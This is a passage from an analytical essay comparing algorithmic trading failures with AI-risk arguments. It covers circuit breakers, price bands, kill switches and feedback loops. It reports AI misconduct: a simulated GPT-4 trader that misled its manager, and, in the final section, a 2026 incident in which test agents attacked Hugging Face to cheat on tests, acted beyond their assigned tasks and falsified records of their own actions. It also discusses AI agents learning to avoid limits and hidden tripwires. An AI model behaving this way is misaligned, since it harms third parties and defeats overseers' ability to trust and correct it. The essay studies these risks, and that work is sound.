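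Citigroup had also run into a size limit in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank, which required a purchase and an equal sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million maximum for one order, so staff split it in two. The exchange accepted one of these orders, for 2 million shares with no price limit, but staff did not notice in time that the exchange had rejected the sale as well. The purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. Because splitting orders is normal and legal, a limit on the size of one order can catch a typing error but does not control how much a firm buys in total.

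### When many firms stop at once

Min and Borch recommend better safety practices at trading firms, but they also note that these practices can harm other traders. A firm that stops trading when prices move strangely protects itself, but if many firms stop together, other traders have nobody to trade with. This happened in May 2010, when automatic stops led many firms to withdraw.

Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy 10,000 shares, and each has programmed its system to stop buying after a 3 percent fall. A seller can find buyers for 100,000 shares until the price has fallen 3 percent, and for none after that. If the firms had chosen thresholds of 2 percent, 3 percent and so on up to 11 percent, only two would have stopped buying at that point. Similar limits at every firm can therefore be more dangerous than a mixture of strict and loose ones, even if each firm's limit is sensible.

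The best reply is that firms cannot safely keep trading on data they don't trust, and that halting the whole market reduces the harm when they stop. During a halt, no firm has to be the last buyer, and the auction that follows gathers everyone's orders before any trade takes place. The record is mixed. On the mornings of the first three halts in March 2020, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January. In August 2015, when exchanges paused funds one at a time, the amount of exchange-traded products on offer near the current price was more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes.

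Some automatic limits worsen a price fall more directly, because they trade. A cryptocurrency exchange may let a customer who deposits $10,000 hold $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's program sells the bitcoin just before that. The sale protects the exchange but also lowers the price, which can push other customers to their limits. If every 1 percent fall leads to forced sales that lower the price by another 0.5 percent, the loop gain is 0.5, and an initial fall of 1 percent grows to 2 percent. At a loop gain of 1 or more, prices keep falling until the forced sales run out or new buyers arrive.

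On 10 October 2025, a sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices set off a wave of such sales on many exchanges. These exchanges have no common circuit breaker, so one exchange could stop trading while prices kept falling on the others.

### Whether severe events became rarer

During regular US trading hours, price bands now prevent a $40 share from being sold for a penny when they are working, and regulators have banned the stub quotes that made such trades possible. It is hard to tell whether sudden falls start less often, because trading pauses cut short the price movements that researchers would otherwise count.

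Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a rough measure of errors. Cancellations fell when the price bands first came into force for large companies, but they also fell for smaller companies that did not yet have bands, so something else was probably responsible. Once the bands covered all shares, there were more cancellations than under the older single-stock pauses, and overall they found no reduction compared with that rule. The bands led to fewer pauses for large companies but more for small ones. After a pause, prices tended to return to the range allowed before it, which suggests that brief shortages of buyers or sellers had triggered many of the pauses.

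That study covers the system's first years and compares price bands with an earlier limit rather than with no limit. More recent evidence comes mostly from the organisations that run the bands. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust them after a year of trading, but this is only mildly reassuring because the exchanges were reviewing their own system.

The limits seem to have made severe events less damaging, particularly for people who would otherwise have traded at absurd prices. The evidence that they have made such events less frequent is weak.

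### What was left for people to do

Officials can still cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a senior officer can review a trade made far from the market price and declare it void. But officials now do this much less. FINRA (2022) proposed to limit such reviews where price bands already gave similar protection, following a change the SEC had approved for one of the exchanges. By July 2026, the stock exchange TXSE (2026) was telling its members that trades within the bands would stand, with few exceptions.

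The new rule gives traders more certainty. It also mostly removes the fear that officials would cancel only half of a transaction, which was one reason firms withdrew in 2010. But an investor who sells at a bad price within the bands can no longer hope that an official will reverse the sale.

Most of the fixes were therefore limits that act without analyst review. Market-wide halts do give people 15 minutes to check their data and positions, which partly restores the pause that factory planners have. That is enough time to consider the state of the market, but not to read the individual orders. A kill switch also usually depends on a person, and Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel one order.

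People still have to choose the limits and keep them up to date, and several of the failures began with mistakes in that work. The 1997 trigger had shrunk from 12 percent to less than 5 as share prices rose. Citigroup forgot about a threshold it had loosened in an emergency, and never copied a useful limit from New York to London. These mistakes are easier to find than a bad order among millions, because limits are few and rarely change. But a limit that is too loose causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so people have little reason to check it.

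US exchanges plan to start trading shares overnight, when there are usually fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC (2026) has approved price bands for those hours, and the exchanges will introduce them in two phases. According to an SEC filing, overnight trading could legally begin without the bands, but the exchanges expect both to start on 6 December 2026.

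## Whether the cases support the operations-research view or the AI-risk view

Automatic limits have contained several failures, but most of the programs involved were following fixed rules. Whether we can learn much about more capable AI from the record depends on the answers to the five questions set out at the start for each case.

### Fourteen cases and five questions

| Case | Did it search? | Where was the fault? | What stopped it? | Did the repair hold? | Did it work against correction? |
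|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline seat control | Yes, through a formula | Model of demand | People in the industry found the error | A better model exists, results at airlines unknown | No |
| Zillow Offers | No | Forecasts, plus alleged increases by staff | Managers closed the business | No repair | No |
| Two booksellers | No | Rules with no estimate of the book's value | Probably a person | Unknown | No |
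| RepricerExpress | Apparently not | Unknown | Unknown, but Amazon cancelled most orders | Unknown | No |
| Amazon's server auction | Unknown | Auction rules | Unknown | Partly, until Amazon replaced the pricing system | No |
| Meta's advertising system | Yes | Model or code | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Flash crash selling program | No | Instruction left out price | It finished its order, and an automatic halt probably steadied the market | New limits reduced the damage from later falls | No |
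| Knight Capital | No | Code | People, after about 45 minutes | An earlier repair was too narrow | No |
| Citigroup's basket | No | Typing error | Automatic limits, then the trader | New limits would catch the same error | No |
| German petrol stations | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing reported | No repair | None reported |
| Q-learning sellers (simulated) | Yes | Objective ignored customers | Nothing | None tried | No |
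| Byrd's trading program (simulated) | Yes | Objective | The researcher | Yes, with few other options open | No |
| GPT-4 share trader (simulated) | To some extent | It broke a stated rule | Nothing | None tried | Misled its manager |
| Vending businesses (simulated) | To some extent | Objective rewarded only money | Nothing | Less price-fixing in some later models, but other deception | None reported |

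Six of the fourteen systems searched to some extent, and four of those six ran only in simulations. The other two are airline seat control and Meta's advertising system. Meta's public explanation does not make clear whether the search or an ordinary bug caused the failure. Zillow, Knight and Citigroup lost large sums through programs that did not search at all.

The best-known failures are therefore poor evidence about loophole-seeking for either side. People also misuse them as evidence for other claims. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that the $23.7 million book is often cited as evidence that pricing programs can collude, although the seller almost certainly made no profit at that price.

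The last column shows that only one program did anything to mislead the people in charge of it, but this is weaker evidence for the operations-research view than it may seem. A fixed rule has no means of working against correction, so both views predict that it won't. An observation changes the odds between two views by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. For Knight's router that ratio is 1, so no number of similar cases would change the odds.

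Suppose instead that a system can evade its operators. Under the operations-research view, there is a 95 percent chance that it won't, and under the AI-risk view, 50 percent. Each time such a system doesn't, the odds in favour of the operations-research view grow by a factor of 1.9, so three independent cases would multiply them by almost 7. The table contains hardly any such cases. The clearest is the GPT-4 share trader, which could give its manager a false reason for a trade and usually did. This supports the AI-risk view, but only modestly, because the case was a simulation designed to put the model under pressure.

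### What AI-risk writers take from the cases

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that automation helped to end the flash crash as well as cause it. Eden quotes the passage in *Book Review*. The exchange had programmed trading to halt automatically because someone had correctly foreseen that trouble could develop too fast for people to respond. Bostrom concludes that safety functions need to be in place beforehand and to act without a person, and he says the same theme will matter for superintelligence.

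Knight's loss supports him, since its monitoring software showed a growing position but could not block an order. But this lesson doesn't favor either view, because exchange engineers had installed the halt as part of their ordinary work, years before anyone applied the idea to superintelligence. They had built it to interrupt chains of stop orders, a danger they understood. If a capable optimizer can find routes its designers never thought of, they will have trouble deciding in advance what should trigger the halt.

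Bostrom also warns that an ordinary algorithm "just does what it does", however absurd the result looks to people. In *Superintelligence*, a summary of Bostrom's book, Grossi (2016) adds that an instruction can be sensible 99.9 percent of the time and catastrophic when its assumptions fail. The fund company's program fits this description well, since high volume usually means plenty of buyers.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, is more concerned with what trading programs might learn. According to *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017), he thinks they are hard to control because they are very fast, easy to copy, independent and adaptable. Knight's router was fast, ran on eight servers and acted without approval, but it did not adapt. A program that does adapt might learn to create price differences with misleading actions and then profit from them. Wellman's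 team had reproduced spoofing in laboratory models, partly to find signs that would help regulators detect it, and Byrd's later experiment showed that a program could learn to spoof when rewarded only for profit.

Wellman's proposal is close to the operations-research view. He wants to study present-day systems and redesign markets to make manipulation less profitable, though he admits this may not be completely reliable. He hopes the lessons will carry over to superintelligence. That is more likely if the lessons come from programs that adapt, but very few of the real failures on record involve such programs.

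### Harm from programs that meet

Other writers on AI risk worry about many programs interacting, even if none of them is very capable. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. One category is harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, and they give the flash crash as an example. They write that people were able to reverse the damage, but that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

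Their fictional "production web" describes how this could happen. In the story, companies hand management over to AI because automated companies work faster, then prefer to deal with one another because slower partners hold them back. People cannot agree on when to slow the process down. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need, so they have no commercial reason to protect people, and they use up resources such as farmland and drinking water.

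Trading has gone through the early part of this story, and a firm that went back to having people review trades first would now be too slow for much of the business. The later part has not happened. Trading firms still need outside investors and customers, and US exchanges agreed on a new trading pause for individual shares about a month after the flash crash. The record therefore gives more support to the claim that competition drives automation than to the claim that people will be unable to agree on limits. Cryptocurrency exchanges are less reassuring, since they still had no common circuit breaker in October 2025.

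Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, argue that programs that are safe alone can cause harm when they interact, because their designers do not know which other programs they will encounter. Two approaching self-driving cars from different makers, for example, might swerve onto the same side of the road, one to its left and the other to its right. *N* programs form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, so going from 10 programs to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Chiodo and Müller propose a register of important systems, licences for people who build or run them, and automatic shutoffs that respond to sudden changes in a program's behaviour.

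The two booksellers fit this account exactly. Knight fits it poorly, because the fault was in its own software and did not depend on how other firms' programs behaved. Knight also shows how hard it is to choose a trigger for a shutoff. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved the firm. That would allow only $390 million over a 390-minute trading day, far too little for a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The shutoff would probably have tripped every normal morning. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which is much better because it distinguishes faulty trading from busy trading.

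Chiodo and Müller also write that only one of the colliding programs needs a working shutoff. That is true of the booksellers, because a cap on either program's price would have limited both. In the flash crash, many firms' automatic stops worked as intended, and the market got worse because so many buyers had left.

This danger may grow if firms use similar AI. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because firms rely on the same data and have more reason to act when others do. The result is theoretical, but it resembles what happened in May 2010. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the opposite, according to *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024). He thinks the number of AI models will grow and firms will profit from using unusual ones, so fewer firms will sell at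 the same moment. Frazier notes that this depends on maintaining competition among AI developers.

### Does speed lead to loophole-seeking?

Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in less than five seconds. (Their multiplier is slightly wrong, but the correct one gives the same answer.) Nobody could have stepped in that quickly. But the faster programs would have gone through the same prices as the slow ones, so a price cap would have stopped them just as well.

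Speed contributes to loophole-seeking when a program uses it to search through more options. An optimizer that compares more plans before each decision is more likely to find one that exploits an error in its model. A fast learning program also has more chances to find a forbidden or harmful strategy that is profitable.

The failures at Knight and in the E-mini market support the claims, made in an essay quoted by OODA Loop (2015), that a machine doesn't need superintelligence to do a lot of damage if people give it enough power, and that mediocre programs are dangerous when nobody checks them. The failures do not support the stronger prediction that fast systems will find harmful loopholes.

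Some accounts blur this difference. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) attributes the flash crash to high-frequency trading algorithms that were "optimizing for speed and profit", and treats it as a case of machines removing obstacles to their goals, including people. The trade records don't show any program removing a person or any other obstacle. The program behind the large sale was selling a set percentage of trading volume, and high-frequency traders' programs appear to have followed their usual pattern.

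### What the operations-research view can claim

Sceptics can reply that the record is much milder than the fears. Investigators traced Knight's loss to one missed server and one misplaced counter. The losses were painful but limited, the stock market recovered within the hour, and programs stayed off once people or exchanges stopped them.

People have also corrected more recent mistakes. In 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft published an earnings report with an extra zero, which changed an expected gain in a measure of profitability from 50 basis points (half a percentage point) to 500. Frazier writes that trading algorithms quickly bought shares, and the price rose 60 percent in after-hours trading before people noticed the error and it came back down.

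Another sudden fall in prices followed a tweet from the Associated Press's account about an explosion at the White House. Quartz's *Experts are divided on whether Twitter-controlled stocks will end us all* reports that a trading expert, Aldridge, defended high-frequency trading by arguing that no long-term investors had lost money because prices recovered so quickly. That is a reasonable defence of the market as a whole, but the recovery did not help anyone whose stop order sold at the bottom.

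The claim that faults are easy to trace depends partly on which faults people notice. A book priced at $23.7 million or a video game at a penny is easy to notice. When the numbers looked ordinary, people took much longer to find the fault. Researchers seem to have taken decades to demonstrate the spiral-down effect, and they had to infer which German petrol stations used pricing software. The owner of a program that adds two cents a litre to the price of fuel has no reason to look for a fault. The well-known cases may therefore make operations research look better at catching errors than it is.

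The losses also stayed finite for reasons that had little to do with the programs. Knight's router had no limit on its losses, and Citigroup's loss would have been far larger without limits that other staff had set years earlier. This still favours engineering, but it concerns the controls around the programs, which were much weaker at Knight than at Citigroup.

### What recovery depended on

The recovery from the flash crash began after an automatic halt, and people contributed mainly later, in the market for individual shares. Frazier instead credits human intervention with making up the losses.

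Several features of financial markets make this kind of recovery possible. Accenture's business was worth about as much when its shares traded at a penny as it had been three minutes earlier, so buyers had a good reason to come back. Officials could undo a sale by changing a record. When Knight could not afford to keep its unwanted shares, Goldman Sachs had enough money to buy them. Some of these features can be missing in other markets. After the penny sales on Amazon, cancelling an order did not bring back goods that a seller had already shipped.

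A blackout is harder to put right than a bad trade, because no official can declare it void the same evening. Chiodo and Müller imagine power companies whose programs switch on customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. Suppose that at 2am a grid has 2 gigawatts to spare, and five companies each have 1 gigawatt of charging to do. Each company's program correctly calculates that its own gigawatt will fit. If all five start together, they draw 5 gigawatts, and the overload could cause a blackout. The blackout might then cut off the communications needed to switch the chargers off.

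This example is hypothetical, and grid engineers have long experience with sudden demand. British suppliers study television schedules because so many people make tea when a popular programme ends. Safety switches in homes cut the power during an electrical fault, and nuclear plants can shut down a runaway reaction without waiting for an operator. Engineers in these fields knew they could not undo an accident, so they installed automatic stops beforehand. The record in finance gives less support for waiting to fix each problem until it appears, as an AI developer might.

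### Limits on a system that learns where they are

Almost every program that automatic limits have stopped had no information about those limits. Brookings objects that, unlike the "mindless algorithms" of the flash crash, AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves towards a goal) could learn to avoid triggering circuit breakers while still pursuing something harmful.

How serious this is depends on what the limit measures. Suppose Knight had blocked all orders once its 33 Account held more than $2 million. A program that learned to keep the account at $1.99 million would have avoided the block, but the firm would still have been safe from the loss the limit was meant to prevent. A limit on the size of a single order is much weaker, because a program can split the order, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018. Limits also fail if the program can move the harm somewhere they don't measure,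 such as by building the same position in another account.

Price bands are somewhere in between, since they restrict each price but move with the market. A share that falls 4.9 percent every five minutes stays within a 5 percent band but loses about 45 percent in an hour. The band still helps, because an hour gives people time to look at the trading and step in. A limit that an AI system can avoid only by acting slowly may be worth having just for the time it gives people to intervene.

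Secret safeguards could also help. Grossi describes Bostrom's idea of tripwires, which disable an AI system as soon as it does something it should never do. One example is a fake internet connection that leads to a shutdown switch. Exchanges publish their price bands so that traders can plan around them, but a tripwire has to stay hidden. It also works best against a single system, because if many copies share what they learn, one copy setting it off would reveal it to the rest.

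Simulations offer a little evidence on how learning programs respond to limits, and it is mixed. When Byrd made suspicious trades less rewarding, his program stopped spoofing and made lower profits. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that simple learning programs can reach high prices without punishing each other's price cuts. Stopping pricing programs from responding to rivals' prices, or penalising those that retaliate, would therefore not be enough to prevent high prices. That is a problem for regulators, but it is not an example of a nearest unblocked strategy, because the programs had this second way of reaching the same prices all along and did not find it by working around a ban.

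People may also be reluctant to use the limits they have. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that authorities cannot simply switch off AI systems the way they suspend trading, because firms would depend on these systems, a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevented, and AI might anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt. The cases support the point about dependence, since disconnecting Knight would have interrupted many customers' orders, but none of the pricing or trading programs adapted to a shutdown.

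A closer test came from outside finance in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part in order to cheat on their tests. It also found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that some falsified parts of the records of their own actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had closed one security gap a few days earlier, and its agents then found other ways to communicate and reach the internet.

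This fits the nearest unblocked strategy better than any of the pricing and trading failures do, and falsifying records makes correction harder, even if the agents did it to pass a test. Supporters of the operations-research view can still reply that OpenAI had a suitable control and was not using it where the agents were running, much as Citigroup had a basket limit in New York but not in London. That reply depends on OpenAI's claim, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. The claim is the company's own assessment, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble.
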